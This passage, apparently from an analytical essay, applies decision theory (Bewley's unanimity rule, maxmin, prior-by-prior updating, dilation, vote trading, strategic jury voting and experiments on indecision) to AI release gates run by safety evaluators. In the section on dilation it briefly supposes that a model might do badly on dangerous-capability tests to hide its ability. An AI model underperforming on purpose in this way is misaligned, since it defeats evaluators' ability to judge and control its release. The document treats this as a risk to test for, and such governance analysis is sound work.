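The developer might also offer the model only to vetted defenders. Suppose that this is worth −5.25 if early access mainly helps defenders and −2.25 if it mainly helps attackers:

| | Release | Restricted access | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | −2 | −4.5 | −8 |
| Evaluator B | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| Average | −3.5 | −3.75 | −6 |

Both evaluators prefer restricted access to holding, so under Bewley's rule the developer no longer holds. Full release still doesn't beat holding under B's prior, so restricted access is the only option the developer can move to. Maxmin also selects restricted access, whose lowest value is −4.5, although the two rules disagreed when the menu had only two options. The twofold rule would still choose holding, because −4.5 is below B's −4.

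Anyone who thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that early access would mainly help defenders should prefer restricted access to holding the model back. For full release, the threshold is 32 per cent. A developer whose decision-makers remain divided may therefore do better to look for another option than to keep arguing about the existing two.

To pass Bewley's test, restricted access has to remove a larger share of the danger than of the benefit, for example by giving the model to people who will use it for defence. Scaling down the release is not enough. If restricted access simply moved every payoff four-sevenths of the way from holding to full release, it would be worth about −4.57 to both evaluators. Under maxmin, it would rank above both holding and full release, because it hedges between A's fear of delay and B's fear of release. But B would still prefer holding, at −4. B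 would oppose any scaled-down version of a release that B already opposes, because scaling shrinks the advantages and disadvantages in the same proportion.

Ortoleva analyses the same pattern. In his model, a person without a status quo may average over their priors, and here such a person would choose full release, which has the highest average. If holding is the status quo, the person first sets aside every option that is worse than holding under some prior, then picks the best of the rest by the same average. This rules out full release, so the person chooses restricted access. If restricted access were not available, the person would stay with holding.

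Ortoleva gets this result by assuming a bias towards the status quo instead of Bewley's incomplete preferences. He adapts axioms from Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005) and derives a set of priors that must all favour a change. His model also determines what people choose when several options beat the status quo, which Bewley's theory does not.

*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) gives a more general version of this two-stage procedure that does not depend on priors. In one form of it, the decision maker scores options on several criteria, keeps only those at least as good as the status quo on every criterion, and chooses the one with the highest total. If each evaluator's expected utility counts as a criterion, this settles the earlier case in which the developer could offer the model to a few hundred customers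 or a few dozen. All five evaluators think both offers are better than holding, so neither is vetoed, and the developer makes the wider offer because its total is about 1.2, compared with about 0.9 for the narrower one.

The procedure also implies that a sufficiently bad status quo has no influence. Masatlioglu and Ok give the example of someone with job offers in Boston and San Diego whose default is to become homeless. Both offers pass the first stage, so the person chooses as if there were no default. Likewise, if every evaluator thought holding the model back was worse than any kind of release, it would not matter that holding back was the status quo.

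These models predict that the decision maker always keeps the status quo when no option passes the first stage. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) predicts only that people choose the default with a probability above one half when no option is best on every attribute. This probably better describes a developer with no formal gate, which will sometimes release a model even when its evaluators disagree.

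Under Bewley's first version of inertia, restricted access becomes the new status quo once the developer has moved to it. A would like to move to full release but B would not, and neither wants to return to holding. The developer therefore keeps access restricted until new evidence brings A's and B's views closer together or someone proposes an option that both prefer.

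## What happens when release decisions repeat and evaluators learn?

Over a series of decisions, a developer that follows Bewley's rule never cycles through choices that leave it worse off, but it can miss gains that every evaluator would welcome. Testing helps if the evaluators agree on what the results mean. Otherwise, an extra test can lead the developer to hold back a model that every evaluator had supported releasing.

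### The money pump

The usual argument against incomplete preferences involves repeated choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes arguments of this kind as attempts to find a situation in which people who break a supposed rule of rationality pay for something they already had, even though they foresaw every choice. For example, the developer in an earlier section withdrew an improved model by citing E and then released the original by citing A, giving up 0.1 in utility for nothing.

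The inertia assumption stops this at the first step, because withdrawal isn't better than continued use under every prior. That answer applies when offers come as a surprise and each option the person accepts becomes the new status quo. Bewley concedes that if the person foresees a sequence of offers, some successive choices may be intransitive. Maximality then rules out a plan that ends with the original model, because that plan is worse under every prior than a plan to keep the improved one.

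The second defence requires the developer to look ahead, or at least to remember where it started. A company whose managers and evaluators change may do neither. Inertia has an advantage as a rule for organisations because it requires only comparing the proposal with what the company is doing now.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. One such assumption here is that the developer will swap between options it cannot rank.

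### Which proposal comes first

Take again the two evaluators who disagree about early access to a model. A gives a 75 per cent chance that it mainly helps defenders, and B gives 25 per cent. Suppose now that holding is worth 0 in both states, and that the developer could make the following releases:

| | Pays if access mainly helps defenders | Pays if it mainly helps attackers | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
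|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open version | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Guarded version | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Release X | 5 | −3 | 3 | −1 |
| Release Y | −3 | 5 | −1 | 3 |
| X and Y together | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The open and guarded versions are two forms of the same model, and the developer can offer only one at a time. Both evaluators prefer either version to holding. If the developer proposes the open version first, it passes and becomes the status quo, and A then blocks any move to the guarded one. If the developer proposes the guarded version first, it passes and B then blocks any move to the open one. Whoever sets the order of proposals therefore determines which version is released, even though the evaluators and their beliefs are the same in both cases.

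A small early improvement can also block a large later one. Suppose the developer first makes a modest release worth 1 to both evaluators, and then proposes one worth 10 to A and 0.9 to B. B would have accepted the second release if the alternative were holding, but now vetoes it because it is worth 0.1 less to B than the first release.

An evaluator who expects this has a reason to veto a release they like. B may veto the open version, worth 1 to B, in the hope of getting the guarded version, worth 3. If A vetoes the guarded version in the hope of getting the open one, the developer releases neither. The developer could avoid this by having the panel compare all the candidate versions at once, with a procedure agreed beforehand for choosing among those that pass.

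### Packages

Releases X and Y are separate products, and the developer can make both. B blocks X and A blocks Y. Yet the two releases together yield 2 in either state, so applying the gate to each one separately forgoes a certain gain.

Bewley's decision maker would not reject both releases if they considered them together, because rejecting both is worse under every prior than accepting both. The fault comes from applying Bewley's test to each release separately. He proves that separate judgements can be compatible with maximality if the payoffs are independent in his sense, and he thinks some such condition is probably needed. His condition requires the set of priors to contain every combination of views about the separate options. If it held here, the set would include a prior that is pessimistic about both X and Y, and releasing both together would fail the test too.

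So a package can get blocked releases approved only when nobody is pessimistic about all of them. If X were worth 3 to A and −1 to B, and another release were worth 4 to A and −2 to B, combining them would strengthen B's objection. An evaluator who thinks advanced AI is dangerous in general will probably object to most of what a developer proposes, and packages would not change that.

### Bewley's insurance example

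Bewley's borrower from the last section expects an income of 3 or 5 and ignores a small chance that someone will later offer insurance. This example shows how a series of sensible steps can produce a plan that is worse than another under every prior.

Spending x gives a utility of log(1 + x), both now and later. Borrowing 2 is best if the probability of low income is one-third, the highest in the person's range. It leaves 1 to spend later if income is low and 3 if income is high. Each unit of insurance pays 1 if income is low and costs 0.5 if income is high. When the insurance is offered, buying a small amount would raise expected utility by 1/12 per unit if the probability of low income is one-third, but lower it by 1/48 per unit if the probability is one-sixth, the lowest in the range, so the person declines.

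If the person had instead borrowed slightly more and planned to buy the same amount of insurance if anyone offered it, the gain per extra unit borrowed would have been:

| | Probability of low income 1/6 | Probability of low income 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| The offer comes | 1/48 | 1/12 |
| The offer never comes | 1/24 | 0 |

If the offer has some chance of coming, a small enough change of this kind improves the plan under every prior. The original plan is therefore dominated, even though the person followed the rule at each step.

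Bewley attributes the problem to the first step, where the person planned by the most pessimistic prior. Someone who had planned by a probability below one-third could rationally have ignored a sufficiently unlikely offer. But Bewley cannot simply tell people to plan by a moderate prior, because sometimes the only undominated plan that improves on the status quo suits a prior near the edge of the set.

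Release gates seem especially prone to this. A developer that keeps narrowing a release until its most worried evaluator agrees is planning around one extreme of the set of beliefs. Suppose an engineer later invents a safeguard with a noticeable cost. The least worried evaluator thinks it isn't worth the money, so the developer doesn't install it. Every evaluator might have preferred a slightly wider release with a commitment to add the safeguard if it became available. A gate can approve such a plan only if evaluators vote on the release and its conditions together.

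The mistake is not inevitable, however. Bewley shows in *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* that a plan can sometimes be maximal without detailed planning for every contingency.

### How a test can end a deadlock

To learn from new evidence, Bewley's decision maker updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule and keeps them all. This is *prior-by-prior updating*. A panel does the same if each evaluator revises their own prediction and nobody loses their seat. For each prior,

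odds of catastrophe after the result = odds before × P(result if catastrophe) / P(result if no catastrophe).

Suppose a test comes back clean for ten in eleven models that could be released without catastrophe, and for one in eleven whose release would end in one. If the five evaluators accept these figures, a clean result divides each evaluator's odds of catastrophe by ten. E's prediction falls from 0.4 to 0.04 per cent, and the release passes. An alarming result multiplies the odds by ten. A's prediction rises from 0.02 to 0.2 per cent and E's from 0.4 to 3.9 per cent, so all five now think holding is better.

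Either result ends the deadlock by moving every evaluator's odds to the same side of the threshold, even though E's odds are still about twenty times A's. For this panel, a reassuring result has to divide the odds by at least about four for everyone to accept the release, and an alarming one has to multiply them by at least about five for everyone to reject it. Weaker tests can leave the two options unranked.

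No test result would change some evaluators' minds. Gong and Meng (2017) prove in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* that someone who starts in complete ignorance and updates prior by prior learns nothing, however strong the data. An evaluator who considers every probability of catastrophe between 0 and 1 possible before the test will still consider them all possible afterwards, and will block the release each time.

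### When new evidence widens the range

New evidence can also create disagreement where there was none. A test *dilates* a probability if, whatever the result, the range of updated probabilities extends beyond the original range at both ends. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied dilation systematically in 1993.

Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, give a standard example with two priors. One prior gives an event G a probability of 0.1, and the other gives it 0.9. Both treat a coin as fair and independent of G. The coin and G "match" if the coin lands heads and G occurs, or if it lands tails and G doesn't. Under both priors, the probability of a match is exactly one half. But once the coin has landed heads, there is a match only if G occurs, so the probability of a match becomes 0.1 under the first prior and 0.9 under the second. If the coin lands tails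 instead, the two probabilities are swapped.

A safety test can have the same structure. Two evaluators, H and J, both put the risk of a release at 0.08 per cent. They plan to test the model on dangerous tasks, and both think it equally likely to do badly (a quiet result) or well (an alarming one). H would take the results at face value. J would suspect a model that does badly of hiding its ability, and thinks one that does well is easier to guard against.

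| | Before the test | After a quiet result | After an alarming result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.08% | 0.016% | 0.144% |
| J | 0.08% | 0.144% | 0.016% |

Before the test, both predictions are below the threshold of 0.1 per cent, so a unanimity gate releases the model. After the test, one of the two evaluators blocks it whatever the result.

This conflicts with a familiar result about single priors. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that a Bayesian should always be willing to look at free information before making a final decision. If H decided alone, H would gain from the test, because release without it is worth 0.2, while releasing only after a quiet result is worth half of 0.84, or 0.42. If J decided alone, J would gain just as much by releasing only after an alarming result. But under the unanimity gate the test makes the release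 worth nothing, so each of them would give up as much as 0.2 to prevent the test. Stewart and Nielsen report that Joseph Kadane and colleagues call such a sacrifice "negative tuition".

Some philosophers take dilation as a reason to reject sets of probabilities altogether. Gong and Meng instead attribute it to missing knowledge about how two things are related. In one of their examples, two patients enter a trial and a fair draw decides which of two treatments each receives. Before the draw, each patient has an even chance of improving more than the other. Once the result is known, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows which treatment is better. The even chance came from the symmetry of the draw rather than from any knowledge of the treatments, so no knowledge is lost when the result is revealed.

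H and J's agreement at 0.08 per cent was similarly shallow, since they already disagreed about what the model's behaviour would mean. More testing is likely to increase inaction when evaluators disagree about which results are reassuring, but should reduce it when they agree on that and the test is strong enough. A developer could therefore ask evaluators to write down, before a test, how each possible result would change their predictions. If the same result would move their predictions in opposite directions, the developer should next investigate the test itself, for instance by checking whether the model underperforms on purpose.

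David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, under a few conditions, Bayesians who see the same evidence almost surely come to agree in the long run. Stewart and Nielsen point out that dilation can still occur in the short run. They also describe *distention*, in which the largest disagreement over any event grows whatever the result. In their example, it rises from 0.1 to 0.167 after one result or 0.107 after the other, although no single event undergoes dilation. According to *Divisive conditioning* (1997), dilation can even persist in the limit in some models. Long-run agreement is also of little help to a developer that has only a few months of tests on a model that will soon have a successor.

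### Dropping evaluators who predicted badly

Prior-by-prior updating never removes an evaluator for having been wrong. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, proposes discarding the priors that gave the observed evidence too low a probability compared with the best prior, then updating the rest.

In Kovach's example, an investor consults three experts about whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink, and then learns that it has not grown. The experts had given this outcome probabilities of 5/12, 10/12 and 11/12, respectively. Prior-by-prior updating keeps all three experts. Another well-known rule, *maximum likelihood updating*, keeps only the third, even though the second gave the outcome almost as high a probability. If the threshold is one half, Kovach's rule drops the first expert, whose probability was only 5/11 of the highest, and keeps the other two.

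Applied to a release gate, this would take vetoes away from evaluators with poor records, but discrediting a pessimist would take a long time if only catastrophes were counted. E gives a release without a catastrophe a probability of 99.6 per cent and A gives it 99.98, so each such release counts only slightly against E. If each evaluator repeated its own prediction every time and treated releases as independent, E would keep its veto until about 182 releases had passed without a catastrophe. A would lose its veto after a single catastrophe, because E had thought it twenty times as likely. Forecasts of more frequent events, such as test results or minor incidents, would separate good evaluators from bad ones much sooner.

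The rule has another drawback. Kovach shows that early evidence can have a lasting influence, because an expert dropped after the first piece of news is no longer there when later news would have vindicated them. In his family of rules, only prior-by-prior updating is guaranteed to give the same result whatever order the news arrives in.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) also looks for updating rules that narrow the range, partly because Bayes' rule can dilate it. A narrower range would let more models through a release gate, but that is an improvement only if there is a good reason to exclude the priors that the rule discards.

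### Unanimity completed by maxmin

A developer that uses the maxmin rule whenever its evaluators disagree can know before a test that it will change its mind whatever the result. Before the test, H and J both value release at 0.2, so the developer prefers to release. After the test, the lower of their values is −0.44 whatever the result, so it prefers to hold. Bewley's theory avoids this problem.

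Unanimity alone cannot produce this reversal, because each evaluator's expected utility today is a weighted average of what it will be after each possible result. If every evaluator would prefer holding after every result, they would all prefer holding now. The unanimous preference for release can disappear, as it does with H and J, but it cannot become a unanimous preference for holding after every result. The reversal comes from maxmin, under which disagreement counts in favor of the sure option.

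Bastianello and colleagues illustrate the problem with climate policy. The climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide may be low, medium or high. All the experts put the probability of "low" at one-third, but they may divide the other two-thirds in any way. A government can choose between two policies, with these payoffs in utility:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy f | 10 | 0 | 10 |
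| Policy g | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Policy g is worth 6.7 under every prior, while f is worth only 3.3 under the worst one, so maxmin selects g. The government then learns whether sensitivity is high. If it is, the two policies are equally good. If it isn't, the updated probability of "low" lies between one-third and 1. Policy f is still worth at least 3.3, but g could be worth 0, so maxmin selects f. The government therefore chose g at first, even though it would not prefer g after learning either answer.

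Their remedy is to add experts. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible pieces of news. For any experts P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ on the original panel, the enlarged panel includes one with the beliefs

Q(s) = P₀(E₁)P₁(s | E₁) + … + P₀(Eₙ)Pₙ(s | Eₙ).

Each new expert takes the probabilities of the news from one original member and the interpretation of each piece of news from others. A set that contains all these combinations is *rectangular*. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that maxmin is consistent over time exactly when the set of priors is rectangular.

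For H and J, one of the new experts interprets a quiet result as J does and an alarming result as H does. This expert predicts 0.144 per cent after either result, and therefore before the test too, so it blocks the release immediately. The developer now holds both before and after the test, which is consistent, but it has given up a release that both of its actual evaluators supported.

Bastianello and colleagues accept that the larger panel leaves more options unranked. Suppose policy f′ yields 10 if sensitivity is low and nothing otherwise. Every original expert gives low sensitivity a probability of one-third and so values f′ at 3.3. They all value g at 6.7, so they unanimously prefer g. The larger panel adds an expert who is certain that sensitivity is low, which leaves the two policies unranked, and maxmin selects f′. They consider this loss of comparisons appropriate for someone who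 dislikes both uncertainty and regret. They note that relying on one expert would also be consistent over time, but that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best one.

For a release gate, the drawback of this approach seems to outweigh its benefit. It prevents a change of mind by giving imaginary evaluators a veto, but finding out whether H or J reads the test correctly would remove the cause of that change.

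### Committees that trade away their vetoes

The AI alignment theorist John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences by comparing them to a committee in which every member can veto a change. Such a committee sometimes refuses to move in either direction between two options, yet nobody can exploit it. He argued that any system with incomplete preferences that nobody can exploit behaves like such a committee. With finitely many options, we can construct the committee by assigning one member to each complete ranking compatible with the incomplete one. The members then all agree on exactly those comparisons that the original preferences make.

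Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would do better to give up some of their vetoes. Their example is about two people, John and David, who share a pizza and are occasionally offered a different one in exchange:

| | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
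| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if the only route is through anchovy, they are stuck, because John vetoes the move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance that neither will use these vetoes. John loses 1 on the first move and gains 2 on the second. David gains 2 on the first and loses 1 on the second. If the two moves are equally frequent, both gain overall.

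If one move is more frequent than the other, the agreement may harm one member. Wentworth and Lorell propose giving up each veto only with some probability, chosen so that the pair ends up with anchovy as often as before. The pair then gets pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Once no such bargain remains, the committee's choices fit a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, since those who have them can gain by completing them.

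The argument assumes that John and David ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract, and that they expect the same offers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that if the two have different beliefs, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though bets or insurance might then help. The argument also requires the members to reach a bargain.

### Could safety evaluators trade votes, and should they?

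If A stopped blocking Y and B stopped blocking X in return, each would lose 1 on one release and gain 3 on the other. So in principle, evaluators could do what John and David do.

In practice, the most worried evaluators would seldom find a trade worth making. In the running example, E values the release at −3, and no release with the same payoffs can be worth more than 1 to E. To come out ahead, E would need at least four other releases that E supported and somebody else was blocking. A pessimist is unlikely to support that many, so evaluators would mostly trade away mild objections, where a veto matters least.

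A trade over time is also hard to enforce. An evaluator who gives way today has to rely on a colleague's promise not to veto a later model that nobody has tested yet. If tests then show that the model is dangerous, keeping the promise would be worse than breaking it.

Whether a trade is desirable depends on whether the two objections could both be right. B objects to X because access probably helps attackers, and A objects to Y because it probably helps defenders. These can't both be true, and X and Y together are worth 2 in either case. But suppose two evaluators are judging two unrelated models. One puts the risks at 0.02 and 0.15 per cent, and the other puts them at 0.15 and 0.02. Each values the pair at 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so each would agree to release both. If the higher estimate is correct for both models, the two releases are together worth −1. The trade has then suppressed a warning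 about each model, though the gate was set up to collect those warnings.

Trading vetoes would also distort the predictions. If a release requires every evaluator to predict a risk below 0.1 per cent, an evaluator who predicts 0.15 per cent can let it through only by reporting a lower number than they believe. Evaluators would also have a reason to invent objections so that they had something to trade.

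A developer can instead get the gain from X and Y by submitting them as one proposal. Each evaluator then reports honestly on the combined effect and can still veto the whole proposal. If the models are unrelated, the developer should keep the votes separate, even though both evaluators would accept the pair.

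## Do people who hold a veto behave as the model assumes?

In laboratory experiments, many people cannot rank uncertain options, and many keep what they already have. But some keep what they have when Bewley's theory predicts they will switch, and others accept a compromise when it predicts they won't. Veto holders may also depart from the model because their vote matters only when everyone else approves, so they may approve a release despite an alarming result in their own tests.

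Most participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers or insurers, and the stakes were small or hypothetical. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction in which people depart from the model than of how far AI evaluators would depart from it.

### What Bewley thought an experiment could show

Bewley doubted that choices alone could separate indecision from indifference. If someone picks x over y, offering them a small bribe to switch won't prove that they were unable to compare the two, whether or not they accept. His testable predictions therefore come mostly from inertia. For example, when the probability of a loss is vague, people facing the loss should offer less for insurance than others would ask to provide it. Bewley cites experiments by Einhorn and Hogarth that tend to confirm this. The maxmin rule would not explain the gap, but private information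 or bargaining tactics might.

Bewley did not claim support from Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people avoided bets with vague probabilities. Bewley's theory allows people to either take or avoid such bets, so the results neither confirm nor contradict it, but they do fit maxmin.

Bewley also sketched a test in which an experimenter shows people a photograph of someone whose age they do not know and offers them a series of bets on that person's age. Each new bet is an alternative to the last one accepted. Under his loose version of inertia, there should be a set of priors under which every bet a person accepts is at least as good as the one before. But under his first version, inertia applies only to surprises. People who have seen two bets will expect a third, and Bewley could not see how to create real surprise in a laboratory. He also considered selling small insurance contracts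 against job loss, and concluded that any such experiment would be "fraught with ambiguities".

### Tests of indecision

Later experimenters mostly tested the two parts of the theory separately. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) tested whether preferences are incomplete in *Are preferences complete?* by letting people postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount, at a small cost. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay. They found preferences "significantly incomplete", but a person might also pay because they like to keep their options open or expect to learn something before choosing.

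Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had participants make 21 choices, without delays, between two urns of 100 balls, where a ball of the right colour paid 15 euros. The first urn went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, and the second had an unknown mix that stayed the same. Participants could also leave the choice to a fair random device. A person with one prior, or one who follows maxmin, gives the unknown urn a single value and so should find the urns equally good in at most one choice. Yet about half of the participants used the random device more than once.

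Carelessness does not explain this well, since hardly anyone did it when a sure payment replaced the unknown urn. Nor did the participants distort probabilities enough to account for it. But people might choose the random device because they like to hedge. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports a further experiment on this point. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) describes the results: about half of the subjects repeatedly chose the random device but sometimes refused to pay to keep it. Someone who valued it as a hedge should have paid at least a little.

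The newest of these tests supports Bewley's description of beliefs more directly. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, had 218 students in Toronto bet on which of two shapes had the larger area, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, so any indecision must come from beliefs. For each shape, participants compared the bet with a lottery and named the winning probability, or range of probabilities, at which they would let a coin toss decide between the two.

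The answers fitted a single prior in 53 per cent of rounds, and participants gave at least one range in 41 per cent. Maxmin does not allow ranges, and wider families of complete preferences allow them only within limits. When participants gave a range, their answers broke the limits of the common models with many priors 90 per cent of the time, and those of a much more general class, which includes most forms of hedging, 43 per cent of the time.

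Bewley's theory predicts that if a person's probabilities that the left shape is larger run from 40 to 70 per cent, their probabilities for the right shape will run from 30 to 60. The four end points should average 50 however wide the range. In rounds with a range, 51 per cent of the averages were between 49 and 51. Halevy and colleagues urge caution because they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory. It had no status quo, and they had to replace inertia with the assumption that undecided people randomise.

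Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment in which fewer than 15 per cent of observations fitted a taste for mixing, while about 75 per cent fitted choices that vary at random. This weakens the hedging explanation, but someone can also choose partly at random without having a set of priors.

### Doubt about the odds or about the values

Bewley attributes indecision to beliefs, but people can also be unsure how much they dislike a risk. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate these two sources of indecision. Their main sample was 639 Americans recruited online, who compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank one gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know. At the end, an algorithm used their rankings to choose a gamble for them. It ignored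 any comparison marked "don't know", so participants had a reason to admit doubt.

39 per cent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only 2 to 3 per cent of comparisons. They did not seem to use it to mean "equal". When the two gambles were identical, 93 per cent ranked them the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they didn't know.

Vague beliefs explained little of this indecision. Of the participants who were unsure about the chance of a verb, 43 per cent were undecided at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent were still undecided at least once. They conclude that most of the indecision came from tastes. Halevy and colleagues removed doubt about tastes and still found a lot of indecision, so beliefs and tastes both seem to contribute.

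An evaluator might therefore predict a risk of exactly 0.08 per cent and still not know whether to approve the release, because they cannot decide how bad the catastrophe would be. That doubt would not matter under a unanimity gate with a numerical threshold, which depends only on the probability, but it could determine their vote under a single-veto rule.

Indecision was much more common in complicated comparisons. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payoffs and wrote others as formulas, about half of the participants said they couldn't rank the gambles. Halevy and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of squares and pairs of rectangles with almost the same areas. Participants picked the larger shape about equally often, 58 per cent of the time for squares and 55 per cent for rectangles. But they gave a range in 32 per cent of rounds with squares and 54 per cent with rectangles, where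 they had to weigh two side lengths instead of one. A release decision has many more than two dimensions, so the 2 to 3 per cent from simple gambles probably greatly understates how often evaluators are undecided.

People may also be undecided without knowing it. Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants the same comparisons again without the "don't know" option, and they reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had stated when it was available. Some reversals were surely mistakes, but they were most frequent in comparisons that other people had marked "don't know", which suggests that indecision caused many of them. Forced choices were also intransitive much more often. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues likewise find that experiments without forced choice help separate hesitant people from irrational ones. A gate that accepts only "approve" or "object" will turn some of this hidden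 indecision into approvals, and a repeat vote might go the other way.

### Refusing ten cents to switch

None of this shows that undecided people keep the status quo. Sautua (2017) tested whether they do in *Does uncertainty cause inertia in decision making?* He randomly assigned people a gamble and offered them a small bonus to swap it for another that looked just as good. The bonus is close to the small bribe Bewley had in mind. The share who refused to swap was 31 per cent with known odds and 49 per cent with unknown odds.

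Someone who fears regretting a switch should refuse it whether or not the odds are known. Someone who follows maxmin should accept in both cases, because the two gambles are equally bad at worst and the new one comes with extra money. Bewley's theory predicts refusal only when the odds are unknown. The 31 per cent refusal rate with known odds therefore measures regret and similar motives, and only the additional 18 percentage points with unknown odds fit Bewley's theory.

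Sautua (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Diversification*, describes a follow-up in which participants first picked a gamble themselves. Of these, 51 chose between two dice, each with a 50 per cent chance of paying 10 dollars, and 49 chose between two bags of red and blue balls with unknown odds. They were then offered ten cents to switch to the other die or bag. With the dice, 47 per cent refused, compared with 61 per cent with the bags. The difference of 14 points is close to the earlier one, but with so few people it could be chance (p = 0.078 on a one-sided test).

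The experiment also has a weakness as a test of unknown odds. In front of the participants, an assistant set the number of red balls in each bag by drawing from eleven slips numbered 0 to 10. The overall chance of winning was therefore a half, and anyone who worked this out had no reason to be undecided between the bags.

People seem to have become more attached to the gamble when they chose it themselves. Refusals were 16 points higher than in the first experiment with known odds and 12 points higher with unknown odds, although the 12-point difference is statistically weak. A developer that picks its own launch date may become attached to it in the same way. Evaluators could also become attached to their first prediction, though Sautua did not test that.

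Next, participants could keep their gamble or split it, playing both dice or both bags for half the prize each. Bewley's theory predicts that people who had refused to switch bags would also refuse to split, because splitting is worse than keeping the original bag under a prior that favours that bag. Yet 20 of the 30 people who had kept their bag chose to split, as did 13 of the 24 who had kept their die. Sautua notes that no major theory of choice under uncertainty predicts this pattern.

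Undecided people may therefore be more willing to accept a partial release than Bewley's rule implies. The rule allowed the restricted access discussed earlier because it was better than holding under both evaluators' priors. These participants accepted a compromise that did not pass that test. An informal panel might likewise agree to release a model to a few customers even though one member estimates that holding is better.

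### Precise experts who disagree

Decision makers often receive advice from other people instead of forming their own priors. Two evaluators might both put the risk between 0.02 and 0.4 per cent, or one might put it at exactly 0.02 per cent and the other at exactly 0.4 per cent. Bewley's rule leads to the same decision in both cases, but real decision makers treat them differently.

*Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people prefer advisers who agree on something vague to advisers who are precise but contradict each other, and find the contradictory advisers less credible. If this carries over to release decisions, an executive who hears 0.02 per cent from one team and 0.08 per cent from another may lose confidence in both, even though both estimates are below the 0.1 per cent threshold and Bewley's rule would release the model.

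Professionals show a similar tendency. *Ambiguity aversion in the field of insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries, who asked for higher premiums when the probability of a loss was vague than when it was known, and still higher ones when the vagueness came from disagreement among experts. An insurer's status quo is not to take on the risk, so a higher premium means more reluctance to leave it. Under Bewley's theory, the minimum premium depends on the highest probability in the set, so it should be the same whether the experts agree on a range or split between its two ends.

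But aversion to conflicting expert estimates depends on the risk. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) found that insurers in the United States tended to charge more when experts disagreed than when they agreed on a vague estimate if the hazard was a flood or a hurricane, but less if it was a house fire. An AI catastrophe is more like a hurricane than a house fire because it would harm many people at once and there are few past cases to learn from. That suggests more caution when experts disagree, though the comparison is loose.

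Conflict among advisers can also give one of them too much influence. Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs*, found in two experiments that people give extra weight to advisers who express certainty. In a release decision, an evaluator who is certain that a model is safe, or certain that it is dangerous, could therefore outweigh several who are unsure. A unanimity gate prevents this error when the evaluator is certain of safety, but not when the evaluator is certain of danger.

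### Approving against one's own evidence

The earlier comparison of voting rules assumed that evaluators vote according to their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that jurors may have good reason not to vote this way when conviction must be unanimous. In this analogy, convicting corresponds to releasing a model, a guilty defendant to an acceptable model, and an innocent defendant to a dangerous one.

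In this example, five evaluators want the same outcome. Half of all candidate models are dangerous, and releasing a dangerous one is as bad as releasing an acceptable one is good. Each evaluator runs a private test, which comes back clean for 84 per cent of acceptable models and 16 per cent of dangerous ones. The error rates come from the earlier case, rounded to whole percentages.

If one evaluator's test is alarming, that result alone makes the model 5.25 times as likely to be dangerous as acceptable. But the evaluator's vote changes the outcome only if the other four approve. If those four follow their tests, their approval means all four tests were clean. With four clean results and one alarming one, the model is about 145 times as likely to be acceptable as dangerous, so the evaluator should approve.

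The others can reason the same way, though. If all five approved whatever their tests showed, their approvals would carry no information, and an evaluator with an alarming result should object after all. In equilibrium, each evaluator approves after a clean result, and after an alarming one approves with some probability s. This probability has to make approving and objecting equally good:

(0.16/0.84) × [(0.84 + 0.16s)/(0.16 + 0.84s)]⁴ = 1.

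The numerator in the square brackets is the chance that another evaluator approves an acceptable model, and the denominator is the chance that they approve a dangerous one. The solution is s ≈ 0.54, so an evaluator who gets an alarming result approves slightly more than half the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Acceptable model released | Dangerous model released |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, everyone follows their own test | 42% | 0.01% |
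| Unanimity, strategic voting | 68% | 8.6% |
| Three of five, everyone follows their own test | 97% | 3.2% |

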